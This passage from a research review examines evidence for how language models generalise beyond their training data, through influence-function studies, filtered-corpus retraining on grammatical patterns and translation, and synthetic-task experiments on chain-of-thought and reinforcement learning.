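A search of part of the sample found steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions outside the top 500, so the answers were not simply missing from the sample. For slopes and linear equations, however, the search found only three such steps, which makes the absence of those answers from the top 500 weak evidence against retrieval.

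The evidence for procedures is strongest for the slope questions. The documents that influenced the answers included a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two *y* values by the difference between two *x* values, and a textbook question about the same formula. More generally, a document that influenced the answer to one question tended to have a similar influence on answers to others of the same type. With 5 million documents, even a tiny correlation would be statistically significant, but the researchers mostly found no correlation for similar-looking questions that required no reasoning. They attribute most of the correlation for the reasoning questions to the procedure, and some to the way the models laid out their steps.

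Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason. For the larger model, however, the most influential documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning than on factual answers, which suggests the opposite. This may be noise, because the top document for the most extreme question was unrelated to that question.

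Together, these results support the fourth explanation of the leaflet problem, a learned procedure applied to new values. They provide no evidence that a model can transfer a method from one kind of problem to another, because the influence scores for different kinds of reasoning were mostly uncorrelated. Documents from code sources were unusually influential across the tasks, but they were overrepresented both among the documents that made answers more likely and among those that made them less likely.

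The most important limitation is that the study ranked only a sample of the training documents. If the models learned these tasks from rare documents outside the sample, the highest-ranked documents in the study would not be the ones that mattered most. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and subtraction with small numbers is not rare. Their argument is good for arithmetic but weaker for slopes and equations.

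The scores also measure the probability of the whole written solution, not whether its result is correct. In the example, much of the solution consists of phrases such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", so a document could score highly because it taught the model how to present a calculation. Finally, the solutions came from versions of the models that were later trained to follow instructions, but the study traced influence only to the pretraining data, so it would have missed any similar exercises in that later training.

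### When a document states the answer but has little influence

The answers to factual questions must come from somewhere in the training data, yet they were often missing from the documents Ruis and colleagues ranked highest. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) helps explain this by separating whether a document states a fact from whether training on it makes the model more likely to give that fact as an answer.

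Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, reduces each document's gradient to a vector of 65,536 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to a standard length. It then compares this vector with the one for the question and answer. Each document's vector has to be computed only once, so they could search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data.

In their main test, the researchers searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of 5,415 facts, and compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. BM25 was better at finding sentences that stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved sentence. The sentences TrackStar found raised the probability of the correct answer more than those BM25 found. Some influential texts only reinforced general expectations,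 such as which names or places are common answers to a type of question. The gap between the two search methods narrowed as models grew and trained on more data.

Taking an extra training step on a document tests something different from removing it from the training data. If a model has already learned a sentence thoroughly, training on it again may have no effect, even if the model could not have stated the fact without that sentence. A low score for a document that contains the answer is therefore poor evidence that the model worked out the answer on its own.

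### Testing the estimates by removing data

Ruis and colleagues also tested their method by removing data. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had received extra training on reasoning and reading comprehension, removed the most influential examples from that training and repeated it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random. This supports using EK-FAC to find important examples, but only for a small stage of training. The researchers could not repeat the test on the pretraining data.

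Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* In one experiment, they trained models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then used influence functions to identify which examples had caused a harmful response. For Llama 2, the top-ranked example was harmful at most 7.3% of the time, no better than the 8% expected by chance. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts instead ranked a harmful example first 97.7% of the time. They blame the poor results of influence functions on errors in approximating the Hessian, training that may not have converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a large change in parameters need not change a model's behaviour much.

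However, they did not test EK-FAC, and they adjusted only a small set of added parameters during fine-tuning. Their favoured alternative, comparing representations, was weak in every setting that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. The choice of method can therefore decide the conclusion, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want.

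Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ran a more demanding removal test that did include EK-FAC. They repeatedly retrained the model, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training examples, and measured how well each method predicted the order of the resulting losses, where 1 is a perfect score. For a model with 2 billion parameters, EK-FAC and another common approximation did no better than guessing. MAGIC, which calculates influence exactly by working backwards through every step of training, scored 0.97.

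This suggests that the straight-line approximation works well for small removals and that the shortcuts for calculating it cause most of the error. But the test is stricter than Ruis and colleagues need. Removing 1% at random combines many tiny effects, and a method could get their sum wrong and still find the few documents that matter most.

MAGIC also requires too much computation for a study like theirs. Each question takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, and MAGIC's language-model tests covered only fine-tuning. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation by measuring combinations of questions in a single backward pass, and tested this method on a language model with 92 million parameters.

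Randomness complicates all comparisons with retraining, because two runs on the same data can produce different models if their starting parameters or document order differ. Ilyas and Engstrom kept both fixed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict how a change in the data affects the range of results from repeated training. They show that influence functions follow from this approach without assuming that the training loss has a single minimum. This is a good answer to the complaint that the influence function formula has no clear meaning for neural networks, but it doesn't make the approximations more accurate.

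### What influential documents contain

Even if the scores predict the effect of removing a document, we still need to know what made it influential. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neither Ruis and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues had isolated the property they were tracing. Rogers, a co-author of the paper, had argued in 2024 that no method could link a model's outputs to evidence in its training data.

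Researchers trained small models from scratch, with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong, which is good evidence that the full model had learned to answer them from the removed sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

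For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples had the right pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", 30% did, although many of the others were related, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, at most 35% of the top examples mentioned both parts of the fact. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one part, such as Paris but not France. Scaling all gradients to the same length was another flaw, because it seems to have favoured very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

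These models had far fewer parameters than the ones Ruis and colleagues studied, and larger models may behave differently. The related sentences could also be real evidence that a model learns from. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested this possibility by removing influential sentences and retraining.

Yu and colleagues found two further problems relevant to (7 − 4) * 7. They taught a model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents contained each fact. EK-FAC recovered 70% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but only 45% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Another method fell from about 90% to below 10%.

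The other problem is that the standard loss gives almost no weight to tokens that a model predicts with confidence. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the standard gradient equals (1 − *p*) times the gradient of an alternative loss based on the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). When a model is 99% sure that "21" follows "3 * 7 =", the standard loss gives that token only 1% of the weight it would have under the alternative. Several methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents when they used the alternative loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

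The sum 3 * 7 = 21 appears in countless documents, and a capable model is nearly certain of it. Both problems could therefore push documents containing this sum down the ranking even if the model had memorized the answer from them. Even a perfect influence score would be low for each document, because removing one of ten thousand copies of a sum would hardly change the model's answer. Yu and colleagues did not re-examine the Cohere models, so this is only a possible explanation for the missing arithmetic answers. It does not explain why Ruis and colleagues found slope formulas near the top of their rankings, so the formulas are better evidence that the models learned a procedure.

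Influence estimates are even harder to interpret for models trained in several stages. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticizes standard influence functions for measuring influence only on the final model, so they cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model's own attempts become training data. Removing an early example could change the model's later attempts, and so the data it learns from. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) shows that analyzing a fixed record of the training data misses this indirect effect.

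## Removing examples and retraining the model

Influence functions estimate how a model would differ if it had trained without certain documents. Filtered retraining tests this directly by removing chosen examples from a corpus and training a new model from scratch on the rest. If researchers remove every example of a pattern and the new model still learns it, that model must have learned the pattern from other text. If the new model doesn't learn the pattern, the original model probably learned it from the removed examples, as long as removing the same amount of unrelated text has a smaller effect.

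Researchers have to remove the whole group of examples at once, including paraphrases, so the experiment is only as reliable as the filter, the program that selects which text to remove.

### Direct and indirect evidence

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days", which puts "a" in front of a plural noun. Direct evidence for this pattern is any training sentence that contains it, such as one with "a fine eighteen months". Indirect evidence is text that lacks the pattern but helps a learner infer it. For example, "a few days" also has "a" before a plural noun, and "six months is a long time" treats several months as a single thing. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains that the distinction comes from research on how people acquire language.

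In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn the pattern from indirect evidence alone. They used a corpus of 100 million words, roughly as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. Their filter found the pattern 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of the corpus's 11.5 million utterances. They removed these examples, repeated other text to keep the total amount the same, and trained new models.

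The test used 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not share their example of the pattern with the corpus. For each phrase *C*, the researchers calculated this score:

score(*C*) = (1/|*C*|) × log [*P*<sub>model</sub>(*C* | preceding words) / *P*<sub>words</sub>(*C*)]

|*C*| is the length of the phrase, and *P*<sub>words</sub>(*C*) is the probability it would have if only the frequency of its individual words mattered. Dividing by this number corrects for the fact that removing sentences also makes their words rarer. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of the time.

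Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and models trained without the pattern passed 47%. Direct evidence therefore helped, but the models learned much of the pattern without it. The models trained without the pattern even rated phrases such as "a blue five pencils" poorly, as people do, although their training data contained no acceptable phrases of this kind.

The researchers also replaced the 2,448 examples with scrambled ones, such as "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on this invented pattern passed only 37% of the items testing it. They learned it less well than other models learned the real pattern without seeing any examples of it, presumably because the rest of English offers little support for the scrambled order.

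In a final check by hand, the filter caught 17 of 18 examples, which suggests that about 140 remained in the corpus. To test whether the remaining examples could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald put only 300 scrambled examples into the corpus and found that they had almost no effect. This is reassuring, though a model might learn more from 300 real examples, since related English phrases would reinforce them.

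To find out what the models had learned from, the researchers removed related phrases as well as the pattern itself:

| Also removed | Example | Number removed | Effect on the pattern's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern with "the" or a similar word | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple", "a dozen" and so on | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large fall |
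| All measurements treated as singular, including the row above | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large fall |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | Large fall |
| Unrelated text | | 571,874 | Little |

Removing the singular measurements made unseen examples of the pattern 36.5% less likely on average. This is good evidence that the models transferred something from "six months is a long time" to "a beautiful five days". The fourth row suggests a more superficial influence. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do in this corpus, and that alone might lead a model to assign a higher probability to "a beautiful five" than to "a five beautiful". This difference in frequency can't be the whole explanation, because simple models that only count runs of two or four words passed none of the items.

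### Fifteen grammatical patterns

One unusual phrase might be a special case. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, applied the method to fifteen patterns in English Wikipedia. Twelve of their filters used an automatic grammatical analysis of each sentence, and three used word lists. They designed the filters to remove too much rather than too little. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, such as the grammatical "Only Bill would ever complain" and the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain". A model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

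*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a follow-up by Dai and colleagues, reports that removing all the direct evidence generally had only modest effects. The models must therefore have learned much of what they knew from other sentences. For some patterns, however, they had little knowledge to lose. On pairs such as "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join", models trained on the full corpus chose correctly only about a third of the time, which is worse than chance.

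Dai and colleagues wanted to identify the indirect evidence without first guessing what it might be, as Misra and Mahowald had done. Their experiment had five steps:

1. They trained five models with 67 million parameters each on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The models differed only in their starting parameters.
2. For each of the fifteen patterns, they used influence functions to rank every training sentence by how strongly it favoured the grammatical sentence in a set of test pairs.
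3. They excluded the pattern's direct evidence, using the filters of Patil and colleagues.
4. They removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.
5. They retrained each model with the same starting parameters and document order, and tested it on pairs that had played no part in the ranking.

For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than this did for every pattern and every model. Averaged over the five models, the additional drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across patterns, with a median of about 12. The table shows six of the patterns.

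| Correct sentence (wrong word or ending in brackets) | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| There aren't many (all) lights darkening. | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| Craig explored that grocery store (stores). | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Tara thinks that she (herself) sounded like Wayne. | 94.0% | 94.4% | 82.7% |
| Only (Even) Bill would ever complain. | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
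| No man has revealed more than (at least) 5 forks. | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (criticized Karen). | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the evidence for a different pattern lowered it by 0.3. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy usually changed little when the researchers instead removed the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test pairs.

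The sentences did share structure with the tests. One test pair was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence ending in "itself". An influential sentence for this pattern was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", where "themselves" also refers to a plural subject despite another noun in between. Across the eleven patterns where a comparison was possible, the removed sentences met parts of the filter's grammatical definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

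Together, the two studies show that these models generalize beyond the examples they have seen, and that they depend on related examples to do it. When Patil and colleagues removed the direct evidence, the models kept most of the ability. Accuracy fell when Dai and colleagues removed related sentences but left the direct evidence in place. Neither experiment removed both kinds of evidence, so for most of these patterns we don't know how much ability would have remained without either. Misra and Mahowald did remove both for "a beautiful five days", and the effect was large.

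The largest falls need a more cautious interpretation. A model with no knowledge of a pattern should score about 50%, so a model that scores 6.3% has come to prefer the wrong sentence. The selection method may be responsible, because it removes sentences that favour the right answer and leaves those that favour the wrong one, rather than leaving the model without evidence. Dai and colleagues also suggest that, for patterns the models hardly knew, removal may only have shifted preferences about the artificial wording of the test sentences. The first three rows of the table are more informative about abilities the models had really acquired, which declined but mostly survived.

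Some of the "indirect" evidence was also very similar to the examples that were removed. The filter for phrases like "that store" removed them only if the noun was on a list of 450 nouns from the test, so "those products" stayed in the corpus as indirect evidence. A model that learns from "those products" and then accepts "that store" has applied a familiar rule to a new word. This fits the fourth explanation of the leaflet problem, a learned procedure with new values, and is a much smaller step than learning "a beautiful five days" from "a few days".

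### Learning the form but not the meaning

A model can use a phrase grammatically without understanding it. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both the grammar and the meaning of "let alone", as in "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid". The phrase occurs fewer than 300 times in the 100-million-word corpus that Misra and Mahowald used.

They tested three grammatical restrictions on "let alone". It normally needs a negative word such as "won't", it can't join two complete clauses, and it can't appear in sentences like "It is the shrimp let alone the squid that I ate". For each restriction, they checked whether breaking it lowered a sentence's score more with "let alone" than with "and". A model had to be right on two versions of each item, so chance was 25%.

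| Text removed | Needs a negative | Can't join clauses | Can't follow "It is" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone", "much less", "never mind", "not to mention" | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| The same phrases, "more than" and "less than" | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 11.2% |
| Every sentence with "let" | 71.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Every sentence with "alone" | 85.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |

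The models kept their knowledge of the grammar when the researchers removed "let alone" and its closest relatives from the training data. They lost most of it when the researchers removed all sentences with "let" or "alone", even though most of these had nothing to do with the phrase. Scivetti and colleagues conclude that the models learned how "let alone" behaves partly from the ordinary uses of its two words. But this removal also made one of the words a token the model had never seen, and a model may handle any sentence with an unknown token badly.

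The high scores may also overstate what the filtered models had learned. "Let alone" can join shortened clauses, as in "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate", so a model should not penalize that sentence more than the version with "and". After the first removal, the test found such a penalty 58.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% before and an expected 25%. The models had apparently come to penalize "let alone" too often, which would raise their scores on sentences that were actually wrong.

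The meaning test began with a sentence such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", which implies that the black pair costs more. Even models trained on the full corpus did not assign a higher probability to the follow-up sentence that matched this meaning. Their score could fall far below 25% because a model that favoured one colour would be right in one version and wrong when the colours were swapped. GPT-4.1, which had trained on far more text, scored 94% on a multiple-choice form of the task, so the items were solvable. For small models, success with the form of a new phrase is therefore poor evidence that they understand it.

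### When related examples mislead

A model can also learn something false from indirect evidence. Someone who has heard "the water boiled" and "Dad boiled the water" might infer from "I laughed" that "Tom laughed me" is correct too. Children make such mistakes and later stop, although adults rarely correct their grammar systematically. According to one theory, called preemption, children gain evidence against "Tom laughed me" each time they hear "Tom made me laugh" where both would have meant the same thing.

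*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) tested this theory on models trained on 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. Models trained on all of this data learned to prefer "Tom made me laugh" to "Tom laughed me". For each of six verbs, the researchers then removed sentences like "Tom made me laugh" from the training data of one set of models, and the same number of other sentences with that verb from the training data of another. If preemption caused the preference, the first set should have given "Tom laughed me" a higher probability than the second set did.

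Models retrained without examples like "Tom made me laugh" generally assigned lower probability to errors like "Tom laughed me". The models seem to have treated "made me laugh" as evidence for "laughed me", perhaps because verbs like "boil" appear in both patterns. Measurements during training fit this explanation. When a model was trained on a sentence like "Tom made me laugh", its predictions for the two forms tended to improve or worsen together. The errors became more likely only when the researchers removed the "made" pattern for all verbs, and this effect was weak.

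Wang and colleagues removed few sentences, from 15 for "smile" to 1,295 for "go", and studied only this one kind of error. Still, the result shows that the process that lets a model accept an unseen but correct phrase can also make an incorrect one more likely, so a phrase's absence from the corpus doesn't show whether it is correct.

### Translation without translated text

Early large language models could translate even though their developers had not deliberately trained them on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined whether the training data for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, contained translations anyway. They searched its 780 billion tokens for passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then looked within those passages for sentences in the two languages that had nearly the same meaning.

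Only 0.34% of the passages in PaLM's training data contained a translated sentence, but that amounted to more than 30 million sentence pairs, with thousands for every language and more than a million for each of the most common ones. PaLM's ability to translate from French was therefore not emergent in the sense of Rogers's French example, because the training data included parallel texts.

To measure how much the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 105 billion tokens. They removed text in stages, replacing it each time to keep the total amount the same. First they removed passages with translated sentences, then all other passages that mixed languages, and finally everything they had identified as not English. The table gives the results for translating French, German, Italian and Spanish into English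 without examples in the prompt. Scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No passages with translated sentences | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No passages that mix languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

When trained without the translated sentences, which made up about 0.5% of its training text, the small model lost 59% of its score. The larger one lost only 7.5%. With five examples in the prompt, the small model lost 5.9 points and the larger one lost 3.0. The larger model could evidently learn much of the skill from weaker evidence, such as separate texts in French and English.

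The model that was meant to train only on English scored a surprising 17.3. It could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Similar words, such as "nation" in English and French, may have helped. But the researchers' language detector made mistakes, so some French and German text presumably stayed in the corpus, and the larger model may have been better at learning from it. We therefore can't conclude that a model can learn to translate French without seeing any French text. For the second row of the table, the filter looked only for whole translated sentences, so the training data may still have included dictionary entries and discussions of what a foreign word means.

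### Lost facts and surviving skills

Developers can also filter training data to keep a model from acquiring an ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters out hazardous biology to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, which may undo a safeguard added late in training. According to the paper's title, filtering the pretraining data builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into the model.

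Whether a retrained model can recover removed knowledge should depend on whether that knowledge is systematic or arbitrary. A model can work out "a beautiful five days" from "a few days" because the two phrases follow related rules, but it can only guess Dante's birthplace if it has never read it. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues fits this expectation, since accuracy fell most on questions for which many relevant documents had been removed. Technical knowledge often combines both kinds. If a filter removes the papers that report a specific measurement, a model might lose that measurement but still work out the general method from ordinary textbooks.

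As in decontamination, a filter meant to remove a fact has to catch every way of stating it. The appendix of *Deep Ignorance* contains instructions for a language model to rewrite a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam, and a search for sentences from the original could miss both versions. This is less of a problem for grammar, because a pattern like "a beautiful five days" has a fixed order of word types that a program can search for. Nobody has a comparable definition for an idea such as a proof technique, and a filter broad enough to catch every version of it might remove most of the text on the subject.

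### From small models to large ones

Apart from the work on PaLM, the retraining experiments on grammar used models with 67 to 115 million parameters, far smaller than those behind current claims of novelty. The translation results suggest that larger models depend less on any one kind of evidence, and so does Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models are influenced by more abstract similarities. If so, experiments on small models may underestimate what large ones can learn from indirect evidence.

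Removing examples and retraining takes too much computing to be practical for leading models. Dai and colleagues trained 275 models with only 67 million parameters each, which took about 5,700 hours on high-end graphics processors. Testing a single pattern this way on a leading model would require repeating its whole pretraining at least once, and several times to separate the effect of the data from chance differences between runs.

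Imperfect filters are also a bigger problem in larger corpora. Misra and Mahowald's filter missed about one example in 18. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is about 59,000 times as large as theirs, so if phrases like "a beautiful five days" were equally common in it, it would contain about 144 million of them. The same filter would miss about 8 million, over 3,000 times as many as the small corpus contained before filtering. Synthetic text could also put the pattern back into the corpus if the model that wrote it had learned the pattern from unfiltered data.

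## Training on artificial data where every example is known

Researchers can avoid relying on imperfect filters by generating the whole corpus with a program that follows known rules. They leave out certain kinds of problem, train a model on the rest, and test it on what they left out. For example, if the program never produced a problem with more than ten steps for the corpus, the training data can't contain one.

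Suppose such a corpus consists of simple problems about boxes of leaflets. Researchers could use it to test three kinds of generalization:

- *Length.* The training problems have up to three steps of arithmetic, and the test problems have six.
- *Composition.* Some training problems multiply and then add, and others divide and then subtract. The test problems multiply and then subtract.
- *Setting.* The test problems need the same arithmetic but are about bees and hives.

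### A failure to combine two familiar steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether models can extend a "chain of thought", the written steps that lead to an answer. Their main experiment used two operations on short strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. In each problem, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string before the answer.

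Two operations can form four ordered pairs. When the test used the same pairs as the training data, the model got every problem right. When the researchers trained it on three pairs and tested it on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, it got 0.01% of the final answers right, although the intermediate string was always correct. The model apparently did the first step and then completed a pair from its training data.

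Another test produced the opposite pattern. A model that had seen the two operations in only one order always wrote the wrong intermediate string for the other order, but always reached the right answer because the order doesn't affect the result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. But the composition test may be harder than it looks. In the three training pairs, whenever the move to the end came first, the letter shift came second, so a model could fit all the data by ignoring the second instruction in those cases. More operations and pairs in the training data would have made this shortcut harder to learn.

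The paper also supports its conclusion with a theorem that limits the expected loss on the test:

*R*<sub>test</sub> ≤ *R*<sub>train</sub> + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ)/2*n*)

*R*<sub>train</sub> is the average loss on the *n* training examples, and *B* is the largest possible loss. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. If the training data contains no problems of the kinds in the test, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore guarantees success when the test resembles the training data, but it doesn't predict failure when they differ.

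In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the letter puzzles require computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or recover from a wrong turn. Goedecke also considers a model with about 600,000 parameters too small to support general conclusions. Zhao and colleagues report similar failures in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and in two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the puzzles. These results answer part of the objection, but the larger models still learned the operations from the same narrow set of puzzles.

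Goedecke's other complaint, that the study has no human comparison, is less convincing for this task. A person who had worked out what each instruction meant could presumably follow the same one twice.

Adding a small amount of the missing kind of problem to the training data, about 0.015%, was enough for the model to learn it quickly. Because so little data fixed the failure, it is important to know what later stages of training can add.

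### Pass@k and reinforcement learning

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable often depends on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

In an invented example with only two problems, reinforcement learning makes the model much better at problem A but leaves it no longer able to solve problem B.

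| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks three times as good. With 128 attempts, the original model solves nearly twice as many problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve could also be solved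 by its original.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the solutions to the hardest school word problems each model had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The trained model's less varied output explains only part of the gap, which remained when the researchers made its answers more random.

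By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than the original model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly selects from what the original model can already do.

Whether pass@k can settle the dispute depends partly on what we mean by an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, but only a 1.6% chance in 16. Raising its success rate to 50% would count as greater reliability if we measured with 1,024 attempts, but would look like a new ability if we measured with 16. For someone who gets one answer and can't check it, the model has gained an ability whichever number we use.

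The study also can't show where the original models' abilities came from, because their training data isn't public and may already have included similar problems.

### Longer problems than any in the training data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by controlling every stage of training. Their program builds each problem in three steps:

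1. It draws a graph of quantities, with arrows showing which quantities are needed to calculate others. Each calculation uses addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the number of operations sets the difficulty.
2. It fills in numbers and works out every quantity.
3. It turns the graph into a story about a zoo, schools or a film festival. It may leave some relationships unstated, such as the fact that a total is the sum of its parts.

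A simple graph might become a story about a city with 3 high schools, as many elementary schools as high schools, and 2 medical schools, which makes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools. The same graph could describe 8 animals in a zoo.

Another program checks the model's written solution. It splits the text into steps of the form "Define … as …" and rebuilds the graph from them. For every quantity in the correct graph, it checks that the model calculated it from the right quantities and got the right value. An attempt counts as correct only if all these steps and the final answer are right, so guessing the final answer is not enough.

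The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts at each problem, it solved nearly all new problems of this length, some of those with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none of those with 15 to 20. They then trained copies of the model with reinforcement learning, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty.

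This practice raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, whatever range the model had practised on. On longer problems, practice with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 too, by up to 42 percentage points. The improvement on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the clearest evidence of a new ability, because neither stage of that model's training included problems that long.

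The model learned little from practicing on problems with 17 to 20 operations, presumably because it almost never solved them and so received almost no reward. Reinforcement learning worked best on problems that the model usually failed but sometimes solved, which the researchers call the "edge of competence".

The gain from reinforcement learning also depended on the mix of problems in pretraining. It was largest, at more than 22 points on the longest problems, when about a fifth of the pretraining problems came from the harder end of the range. It shrank when pretraining had covered those problems thoroughly.

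Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides of the dispute have studied different problems. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining had probably covered well. Studies that found new abilities used artificial tasks that pretraining had hardly covered. In one of these studies, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to handle unseen combinations of functions that the original model could not handle.

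This explains why reinforcement learning sometimes adds nothing. If a model can already solve nearly every problem in 128 attempts, its pass@128 can hardly rise. But this doesn't explain why the models Yue and colleagues tested lost the ability to solve some problems.

### How much exposure a new setting needs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could transfer what it learned from zoo problems to school problems. Pretraining always included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but school problems were rare and usually had only two operations. The table shows how the results depended on the model's training data.

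| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% with two operations | 50% | No useful transfer |
| 1% with two operations | 50% | Strong transfer, even to 20 operations |
| 1% with two operations | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 1% with two operations | 10% | pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1% with 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

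The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a skill to a new setting only if the model has already seen the basic steps in that setting. They describe 1% as sparse exposure, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens. In most of the successful cases, reinforcement learning also included school problems, so the setting was no longer new when they tested the model. The last row is the best evidence of transfer because reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

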